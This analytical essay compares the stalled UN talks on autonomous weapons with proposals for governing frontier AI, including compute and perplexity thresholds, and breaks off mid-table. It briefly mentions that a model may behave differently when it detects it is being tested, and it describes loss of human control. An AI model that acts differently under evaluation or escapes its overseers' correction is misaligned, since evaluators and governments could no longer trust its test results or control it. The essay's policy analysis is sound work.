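# Lessons from autonomous weapons diplomacy for the international governance of advanced AI

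## The autonomous weapons talks and the effort to govern frontier AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 states have discussed, mostly at the United Nations in Geneva, whether such weapons need their own international rules. They have agreed on some general principles but not on a treaty. Governments have meanwhile taken up the wider problem of how to govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier AI. Some of the proposals for frontier AI resemble what diplomats have tried for weapons, and many of the same governments would have to accept them. The Geneva record is therefore useful to anyone drafting rules for frontier AI, provided the two cases are alike in relevant respects.

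### The weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross paper *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person activates or launches it, the weapon uses sensors to monitor its surroundings and strikes when something matches a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is.

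The Harpy, made by the Israeli company IAI, is a fairly simple example. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and describes how it searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. The crew decides when and where to send it, but no one chooses which radar it attacks. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts the Harpy with the HARM, a homing missile also built to attack air defences. A human directs the HARM, which then has only a short flight to find its target.

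The definition does not require modern AI. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, a much narrower task than anything people use a frontier model for. It is autonomous because of the step that the human leaves to the machine.

### The convention

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), a treaty that binds the states that consent to it. It entered into force in December 1983 and now has 128 parties, according to United Nations records. The convention rests on two older rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. These rules forbid indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

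The convention itself bans no weapon. It is a framework, and the prohibitions sit in its protocols. A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty, and each CCW protocol deals with one kind of weapon or its remains. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA, lists five:

| Protocol | Subject | Main rule |
|--|--|--|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | Bans weapons designed to injure with them |
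| II (amended 1996) | Mines, booby traps and similar devices | Bans some types, restricts others |
| III | Incendiary weapons | Bans their use against civilians |
| IV (1995) | Blinding laser weapons | Bans their use and transfer |
| V (2003) | Explosive remnants of war | Requires clearance and protection of civilians |

Protocol IV is the encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons, because states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. The most recent protocol, Protocol V, is more than twenty years old.

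Article 8 sets out how to add a sixth protocol. Any party may propose one on a category of weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies the other parties and asks whether they want a conference. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the Secretary-General convenes one and invites all states, including those outside the convention. The conference may then agree on the protocol, which enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to be bound by it. The convention's text does not mention consensus, but in practice the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a proposal.

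Even if every party helped adopt a protocol, it would bind only those that chose to accept it. A state joining the convention must accept at least two protocols but can decline the rest. In July 2023, by UNODA's count, the convention had 126 parties, but only 109 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 the one on explosive remnants. A reluctant power can therefore stay outside a protocol without leaving the convention. The drafters saw this difficulty, and the preamble stresses that it is desirable for all states to join, "especially the militarily significant States".

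The framework convention also has no mechanism for verification, which means collecting and assessing evidence that parties are keeping an agreement, for example by inspecting weapons sites. None of the convention's eleven articles provides for inspectors or compliance reports. The depositary informs states of signatures, consents and withdrawals, but has no duty to check anyone's conduct.

### The talks

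The first public warnings came from UN human rights experts and campaigners. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces them to 2010, when Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised "lethal robotic technology" with the General Assembly and asked for safety standards and testing. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, recommended national moratoriums and a high-level panel that would propose an international framework within a year. States moved more slowly. Blanchard and Goussac suggest this may be due to a lack of public outrage, since existing autonomous weapons had caused little controversy and fully autonomous ones still seemed a matter for the future.

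The CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons late in 2013, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, and held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. They then created the Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, which began work in 2017. The GGE includes all CCW parties rather than a small committee of specialists, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. Its first mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". As Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the parties deliberately kept the mandate broad because three years of informal talks had left them with very different views of what the problem was.

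The GGE's main product so far is a list of eleven guiding principles. It agreed on ten in 2018 and added one in 2019. UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* records that the parties endorsed the full list that November. The first principle is that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. The second is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Others call for a responsible chain of human command, legal review of new weapons, and safeguards against hacking and acquisition by terrorists. Two more are that the technology should not be treated as if it were human and that peaceful uses of it should not be hampered.

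Under the principle added in 2019, human–machine interaction should ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law. The amount and kind of interaction depend on the weapon and the circumstances. The group's term, "human–machine interaction", is vaguer than "human control", which most delegations preferred. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's report that year.

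None of the eleven principles requires states to give up a specific weapon. They are soft law, a term for declarations, principles and voluntary commitments that state what governments expect of one another without creating legal obligations. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out in a critical note that France and Germany presented them as a "political declaration". The GGE had affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which postponed the main dispute over whether existing law is enough.

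Russia and the United States argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with humanitarian law, for instance by allowing more precise attacks. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan were among the states that expected the opposite. Brazil feared that such weapons would weaken the principle that someone must be held responsible for an attack. Many delegations saw promise in national legal reviews, in which a state examines a new weapon before adopting it. Austria replied that each state conducts such reviews at its own discretion, so they do not help build an international standard.

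Proposals for the outcome differed just as widely. Amandeep Singh Gill of India, as chair of the GGE, had grouped them into proposals for a legally binding instrument, a political declaration and a clarification of existing law. States agreed more on structure than on legal form. A growing number came to support a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but they still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

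*Milestones in the Global Legal Framework for Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a campaign timeline, recounts that the CCW's five-yearly review conference ended in December 2021 without consensus on binding controls. Supporters of a treaty then began to work outside the CCW as well. In October 2022, Austria delivered a statement in New York for 70 states, calling for internationally agreed rules and limits. A year later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2023, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In his 2024 report, Guterres repeated the 2026 deadline and endorsed the two-tier approach, including a ban on weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully.

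Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly includes every UN member and can adopt a resolution over objections, though its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. It can also discuss subjects that the CCW talks in Geneva largely leave aside. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 96 states attended two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, where they could consider police use of autonomous weapons and the risk that these weapons will spread to armed groups. Most of the states there still regarded the CCW as the right place for the main work, at least for now.

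In Geneva, the GGE had by then received a three-year mandate, running to the end of 2026, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a "rolling text" that delegations repeatedly reviewed and revised. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 parties that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on that text. Other states replied that existing law was sufficient and that the group should keep studying how it applies. That December the UN General Assembly, in its third resolution on the subject, urged the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

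On 21 November 2026 the parties gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. They left open whether it would be legally binding, The News International reported in *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write programs, summarise a contract and help to plan an experiment. A model at the frontier this year may no longer be among the most capable next year. Private companies build most of these models, largely for civilian customers, but the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military, or both beneficial and harmful, applications.

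The overlap with autonomous weapons is therefore only partial. Autonomous weapons such as the Harpy contain no frontier model, and a frontier model is not itself a weapon, although an army could build one into its targeting process. International institutions also mostly handle the two subjects separately. In their survey of diplomacy in 2025, Bruun and colleagues treat military and civilian AI as separate tracks, with the GGE on the first and the new UN scientific panel on the second.

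Governments have named several dangers from frontier AI. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. Deliberate harm, or misuse, includes a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers, or a group seeking its help to make a biological weapon. Accidents are unintended failures, such as when a company relies on a model for a task it performs badly. Loss of human control, the most contested danger, refers to an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they cannot correct or stop.

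The proposed remedies vary in how much they would require of states. A treaty could oblige governments to license the largest models or limit the computing power developers may use to train them. Red lines are narrower. They are agreed limits on what an AI system may do, or on what people may do with it, that are meant to hold without exception. A common proposal is to ban letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. States could write a red line into a treaty or merely declare it, which would make it soft law. Other proposals would create a verification body, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such a body would need something to inspect and permission to inspect it, and the CCW offers little guidance on either.

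Diplomacy on AI and security is still at an early stage. Bruun and colleagues found that many of the 2025 conversations were about agreeing on terminology and identifying concerns, and had not reached concrete measures. The weapons talks began in much the same way, but talks on frontier AI need not follow the same course.

Informed observers emphasize different reasons why the weapons talks stalled. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who covers the negotiations in a newsletter, blames the consensus rule and the two powers that used it most. A year earlier, Blanchard and Goussac gave a broader explanation, citing states' difficulty in putting their concerns about the technology into workable concepts, the limits of the available processes, and eroded trust among governments. These accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies.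 If the consensus rule was the main obstacle, governments working on frontier AI could avoid it by choosing another forum. If the main obstacle was that powerful states did not want to be bound, a new forum might produce a treaty without the countries that matter most to it. The lessons for frontier AI therefore depend on which features of the weapons talks caused the stalemate and whether frontier AI shares them.

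## When one failed negotiation tells us about another

The forecast that diplomacy on frontier AI will go the way of the weapons talks rests on a short argument:

1. The weapons talks stalled because of some feature, F.
2. Diplomacy on frontier AI has F too.
3. So diplomacy on frontier AI will stall.

To conclude that AI talks will stall because they share a feature with the autonomous weapons talks, we have to assume that the feature is enough to stall a negotiation whatever else differs between the two cases. Someone who urges governments to avoid that feature, for instance by choosing a forum without a consensus rule, assumes instead that the weapons talks would have succeeded without it. The first assumption can be true even if the second is false. A flat battery is enough to keep a car from starting, but charging it will not get the car moving if the tank is also empty.

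### Several causes at once

The weapons talks had at least five faults of this kind. Every party had a veto, states disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was, and some armies wanted the weapons. The convention had no means of checking compliance, and no catastrophe had pushed governments to act.

Judging by the last night of the November 2026 conference, the veto seems to have caused the failure. By Løvold's account, a clear majority had earlier backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and its supporters kept weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which might not have been binding at all. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half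 later, both were gone from the text.

But a veto matters only when some state wants to use it. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

The effect of the dispute over definitions is just as hard to isolate. Laura Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that India wants a definition first, since states otherwise cannot know what they are regulating. Pakistan and Palestine disagree, partly because they see autonomy as a capability that armies can add to existing weapons. A dispute like this could delay negotiations even if every state wanted a treaty. A state that does not want one could also prolong the dispute deliberately, and the two cases would look much the same to an outside observer.

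### Comparisons with other agreements

Other arms agreements help to separate these causes, because some faced one obstacle and not another. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity onwards, including failures, and concluded that a weapon's military value matters most. Eight of the agreements they cover make useful comparisons:

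| Agreement | Shared with the autonomous weapons talks | Different | Result |
|--|--|--|--|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Veto; no inspections; no prior disaster | Little military cost | Ban; no state has fielded them |
| Landmines, 1996 (CCW) | Veto; military value | Many civilian victims | Restrictions, no ban |
| Landmines, 1997 (outside the CCW) | Military value | No veto; many civilian victims | Ban without the US, Russia or China |
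| Cluster munitions, 2008 (outside the CCW) | Military value; disputed definition | No veto; many civilian victims | Ban with exceptions, without the US or Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspections | Limited military value | Ban; secret Soviet violations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Some military value | Inspections; earlier use in war | Ban, mostly kept |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | High military value | Inspections; five powers keep their weapons | Slower spread |
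| START, 1991 (US and Soviet nuclear arsenals) | Veto; high military value | Two parties; inspections; mutual limits | Smaller arsenals |

The ban on blinding lasers rules out the most explanations for failed negotiations. States adopted it by consensus, with no inspections and before anyone had used the weapon, so those three conditions together are not enough to stop a treaty. The case lacked military demand, and armies gave up little by accepting the ban, though accounts of why differ. Bruun observes that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest. Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers would undoubtedly have been useful, and give more credit to the narrow wording. The protocol covers lasers designed to blind permanently, while "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, remain legal.

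Landmines come closest to a controlled experiment, since states negotiated over the same weapon in two forums within two years. Only 14 states supported a ban at the CCW's 1995 conference, and the protocol that the parties adopted the next year still allowed anti-personnel mines. Supporters then negotiated outside the convention, and 122 states signed a total ban in 1997. The comparison is imperfect because campaigners were winning over governments throughout that time, but the veto clearly stood in the way of a ban inside the CCW. Negotiating without a veto did not bring in the largest military powers, and in 2025 several European members of the treaty announced or pursued plans to withdraw because they still saw value in mines.

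The cluster munitions treaty shows how negotiators can settle a dispute over definitions when they want an agreement. It bans cluster munitions "under any circumstances" but defines them to exclude some weapons that scatter submunitions. Australia, for example, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions.

Countries agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention despite its weak verification, which made cheating easier. High military value does not always prevent agreement either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members promise not to acquire any. START limited both superpowers' arsenals without requiring either to disarm.

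The best candidate for F is therefore a veto held by a state that expects to lose more from the treaty than it gains. This fits both the mine talks inside the CCW and the talks on autonomous weapons. But it is close to a truism, because it does not explain what would make a treaty worth more to Russia or the United States than the weapon.

Eight cases cannot settle the matter because they differ in many ways. Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* (2026), emphasises timing. States banned blinding lasers before armies came to depend on them, whereas mines were already part of many arsenals. But lasers and mines also differed in military value, so comparing them cannot show whether timing or military value mattered more.

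Whether frontier AI has the same combination depends partly on choices governments have yet to make. They can pick a forum without a veto and propose something less demanding than giving up the technology, but they have less control over its value. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and argues that the incentives to develop AI are far stronger, because its military and economic uses reinforce each other. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points to another difference from the nuclear case. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. A government that expects a lasting monopoly from winning an AI race may see no comparable reason for restraint.

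Even a correct explanation of one failure may not hold for long. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. It failed, and scholars still disagree about why. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one account in which the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and another that also blames secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics. Yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in force by 1970. The treaty was much less ambitious, but it showed that the Baruch Plan's failure did not mean the superpowers would never agree on nuclear controls.

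### The limits of learning from treaties that exist

Another approach is to start from agreements that governments did conclude. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, chose five arrangements as guides to AI:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)
- the START treaties
- the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention
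- the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods
- the Biological Weapons Convention.

For each, they asked what it was meant to achieve, what powers it created, who made the decisions, and what happened when a state appeared to break the rules.

Wasil and colleagues' main conclusion is that verification is essential. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a short-notice inspection of another member, which has no right to refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 that employed more than 50,000 people. Wasil and colleagues add that inspections have to protect commercial and military secrets, and that an AI institution would need enough technical staff to keep up with the field.

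Thirteen of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and an AI body might similarly reserve influence for the leading AI powers. It could attract other members by sharing beneficial uses of AI, much as the IAEA helps countries with peaceful nuclear energy. Requiring consensus can cause gridlock. Russia has impeded updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export control lists, and the other members have no formal way to expel it. Two-party treaties avoid that problem but depend on relations between the two countries. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the latest US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine.

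The case for formal verification is not clear-cut. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, but Iran's secret nuclear work was also revealed by outsiders, an Iranian opposition group, in 2002. IAEA inspectors then went in and found that Iran had violated its obligations. Scharre and Lamberth, who looked at many more agreements, conclude that states need some way to observe one another but not always formal inspections. The 1899 ban on expanding bullets has no inspection system, yet armies have largely kept to it on the battlefield. Formal verification is rare outside the nuclear field. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only two other major agreements since the Second World War that require it: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that states have since abandoned.

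A more basic limit is that all five cases are agreements that governments concluded. They are useful for studying how an agreement works, but they cannot explain why some negotiations produce one and others do not. Perhaps negotiators also offered to share benefits in many talks that collapsed. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how much the choice of cases can matter. She tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

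*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) runs the same risk. It relies mainly on the nuclear analogy, partly because nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers successfully building verifiable agreements. That record is a good reason to borrow designs from nuclear treaties, but a case chosen partly for its success is a poor guide to the odds of reaching a similar agreement on AI.

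Looking only at the autonomous weapons talks can mislead, because a feature that seems to have prevented agreement in Geneva may also have been present in talks that succeeded. Explanations for why talks failed also differ. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues attribute this at one point to doubts that the protocol would catch cheats, and at another to worries about proprietary information. Daley adds disputes over biodefence and export controls.

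It takes less evidence to warn that a negotiation could fail than to predict that it will. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that many use it in ways that do not depend on a close resemblance between the two, for example to identify approaches that are unlikely to work. The autonomous weapons talks can serve the same purpose. They show that majority support and a decade of expert discussion do not always lead to treaty negotiations, though we cannot tell from one case how often this happens.

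### Whether the weapons talks failed

Some of those involved would object to calling the talks a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the November 2026 outcome a "significant achievement", ABC News reports, while acknowledging that others might view it less favourably. More than 100 states had pushed for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Most states had also come to support the two-tier approach, which the talks helped to develop.

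The history of landmines gives this objection some support. The 14 states that supported a mine ban in 1995 had also just failed to persuade the rest of the CCW, but two years later they had a treaty. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons begin their next attempt with a much larger coalition.

That coalition agrees on less than its size suggests, because states still dispute what belongs in each tier. The final mandate omits the words "prohibitions and restrictions", so it does not secure even the two-tier structure they describe. Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful only when it restrains what states do, and by that standard the talks have achieved little so far. Activists say some armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently.

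The autonomous weapons talks suggest that most governments might agree on the outline of a rule for frontier AI while the few whose companies build the technology refuse to negotiate it. A large majority would then count for less than it did with landmines, because most countries have no frontier models to give up. Members of the mine treaty had stockpiles of their own, and together states have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since 1997.

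## Defining what an agreement covers

More than 100 states wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but they did not all mean the same weapons. Blanchard and Goussac found that these states were still divided over definitions in 2025, after more than a decade of talks. States had good reason to argue, because a definition can determine whether a treaty covers an army's existing weapons. Frontier AI is harder to define because the systems that count as frontier keep changing.

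### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A 2012 US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The Red Cross similarly defines it as a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. The directive exempts mines, but the Red Cross has described them as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

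In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition, which covered only weapons with five characteristics. The weapon had to (1) be lethal, (2) operate without human control throughout its task, (3) be impossible to stop once started, (4) kill regardless of conditions and targets, and (5) learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. It is hard to name an existing weapon with all five, or an army that would want a weapon it could not stop. A ban using this definition would have required China, or any other country, to give up very little.

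The GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) spent years on a "working characterisation", a provisional definition that states could still change. The July 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), covered a weapon that "can select and engage a target" after activation. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) required that the weapon be able to "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

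Some delegations worried that the extra verb, "identify", could narrow the definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A state might argue that a weapon reacting to a radar signal does not identify anything. The chair therefore added that a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, or if an army uses it only to damage objects or injure people. A last proviso leaves room to exclude "certain types of systems" later.

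### Two weapons under each definition

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends warships. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires, but a sailor can stop it. Blanchard and Goussac note that the 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons identified close-in defences of this type as forerunners of such weapons. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, attacks enemy radars that no one has individually chosen.

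| Definition | Phalanx | Harpy |
|--|--|--|
| US directive | Covered, with lighter review | Covered |
| Red Cross | Covered | Covered |
| China's five characteristics | Not covered: the crew can stop it | Not covered: it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| GGE, December 2025 | Covered | Covered |

The directive exempts weapons like the Phalanx from senior-level review when they protect a crewed ship against fast attacks and do not target people. A broad definition can therefore be combined with light rules for weapons that cause little concern.

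Small changes to the GGE's text could have excluded both the Harpy and the Phalanx. In September 2026, according to an unofficial United Nations (2026) transcript, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. Another proposal would have covered only weapons "designed to" do what the text describes, and Ireland objected that this would create a loophole. If states had combined the two proposals, the owner of a Harpy could have said that its purpose is to destroy radars, even if the explosion kills the crew. The owner of a Phalanx would have had an easier case, because the missiles it shoots down have nobody aboard.

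Delegations also disagreed about weapons that find a target on their own after a soldier has chosen it and fired. The draft excluded these weapons if people had already picked the target or a "specific group of targets". Several delegations preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that under the first wording a weapon might still choose its own targets within a broad category, while under the second a human would have chosen each one. Ireland, supporting a Brazilian proposal, added that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a weapon flies.

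A second United Nations transcript records how the chair interpreted the definition on the session's last day. The chair's interpretation was that a "specific group" is one that the people planning the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and that the definition still covers a weapon that picks its targets within a category. On that reading, the definition covers a Harpy searching for any enemy radar but not a HARM missile fired at a known radar. The chair also said that the test was what a system "is capable of", and that the group had not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function.

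### Definitions and delay

Supporters of a treaty have long complained that some states use arguments over definitions as a delaying tactic. The September session gives the complaint some support. With less than 30 hours left, delegations were still discussing where to put the word "specific". Ireland called the search for a watertight definition before negotiations futile, and Bangladesh said it was not seeking perfection and wanted negotiations to begin. But the placement of the word affected which weapons a treaty would cover, so the length of the argument does not prove bad faith.

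Progress on the definition did not lead to a treaty either. Turkey said it was ready to accept the text but insisted that the text should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. Two months after the session, according to Løvold, the fight was over whether to "negotiate" at all. The years spent on definitions may have slowed the talks, but an agreed definition would not have changed what Russia and the United States wanted.

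In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to keep the definition broad and put the limits in separate rules. One rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Another would restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, because it may be carrying civilians a few hours later. The definition covers both the Phalanx and the Harpy, but both could remain legal under these rules. States have less reason to fight over a definition if the weapons it covers are not automatically banned.

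### Four ways to define frontier AI

Frontier models differ from other models only in how capable they are, whereas autonomous weapons are distinguished by a step they take without a person. Lawmakers therefore need some scale on which to set a threshold for frontier models.

The most common scale is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for its reporting rule at 10^26 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number.

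*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this suited regulators. Developers made better models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger pretraining runs needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track. Regulators could also roughly forecast what the next model could do by using "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources that went into it.

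Engineers estimate training compute as 6ND. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

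6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of California's threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have stayed below the EU's threshold by using fewer than about 4.1 trillion tokens and would have needed about 41 trillion to reach California's.

The formula still leaves choices about what to count. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those N should include only the active parameters. The formula also omits reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks such as programming and its developer rewards good results. Compute remains an attractive measure, partly because inspectors might be able to check it.

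Lawmakers could instead set a threshold for measured capability, such as a score on tests of hacking or biological knowledge. This is closer to what they care about, and it resembles the GGE's choice to define weapons by what they can do. But IAI knows and advertises what a Harpy can do, whereas the developer of a frontier model learns much of what it can do only after training. Test scores also depend on how skilfully the testers draw out the model's abilities, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

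A third option is to regulate developers by size. California applies its strictest requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares universities and start-ups and is easy to check from company accounts. Revenue would work badly in a treaty, though, because a military laboratory has none and a new company can spend billions on training before it sells anything.

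Governments can also let an expert body decide which models an agreement covers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, including after an alert from a scientific panel. Experts can identify an unexpected model that any formula would miss. For an international agreement, however, governments would have to settle who appoints the experts and whether a country could reject their decision about one of its own companies.

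### What erodes a compute line

Better algorithms do the most to weaken a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many were far below that line, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A treaty that relied on the 10^26 line alone would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

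Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, creates another gap. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth of the EU's threshold. That total excludes the larger model's compute unless the rule's drafters include it. The small model will usually be weaker than the larger one, but it may be good enough at the one task that worried the drafters.

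Developers can also use compute when a model runs. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so letting a model reason for a hundred times as many tokens takes about a hundred times as much compute. This can make the answer much better without adding to the training total.

### The perplexity proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman instead proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and could measure their progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

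A model reading a text gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss. A lower loss means better predictions, so a limit would be a value developers promise not to go below.

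*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), had made the technical case eight days earlier. Pachocki sees better prediction as the main source of new and surprising abilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 and wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would account for improved pretraining algorithms, because perplexity falls whether a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently.

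It would also need frequent attention. Using OpenAI's data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of the company's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. The GGE, by comparison, held two week-long sessions in 2026. The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement, a concern that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on little data.

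Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss is blind to reinforcement learning. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

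| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
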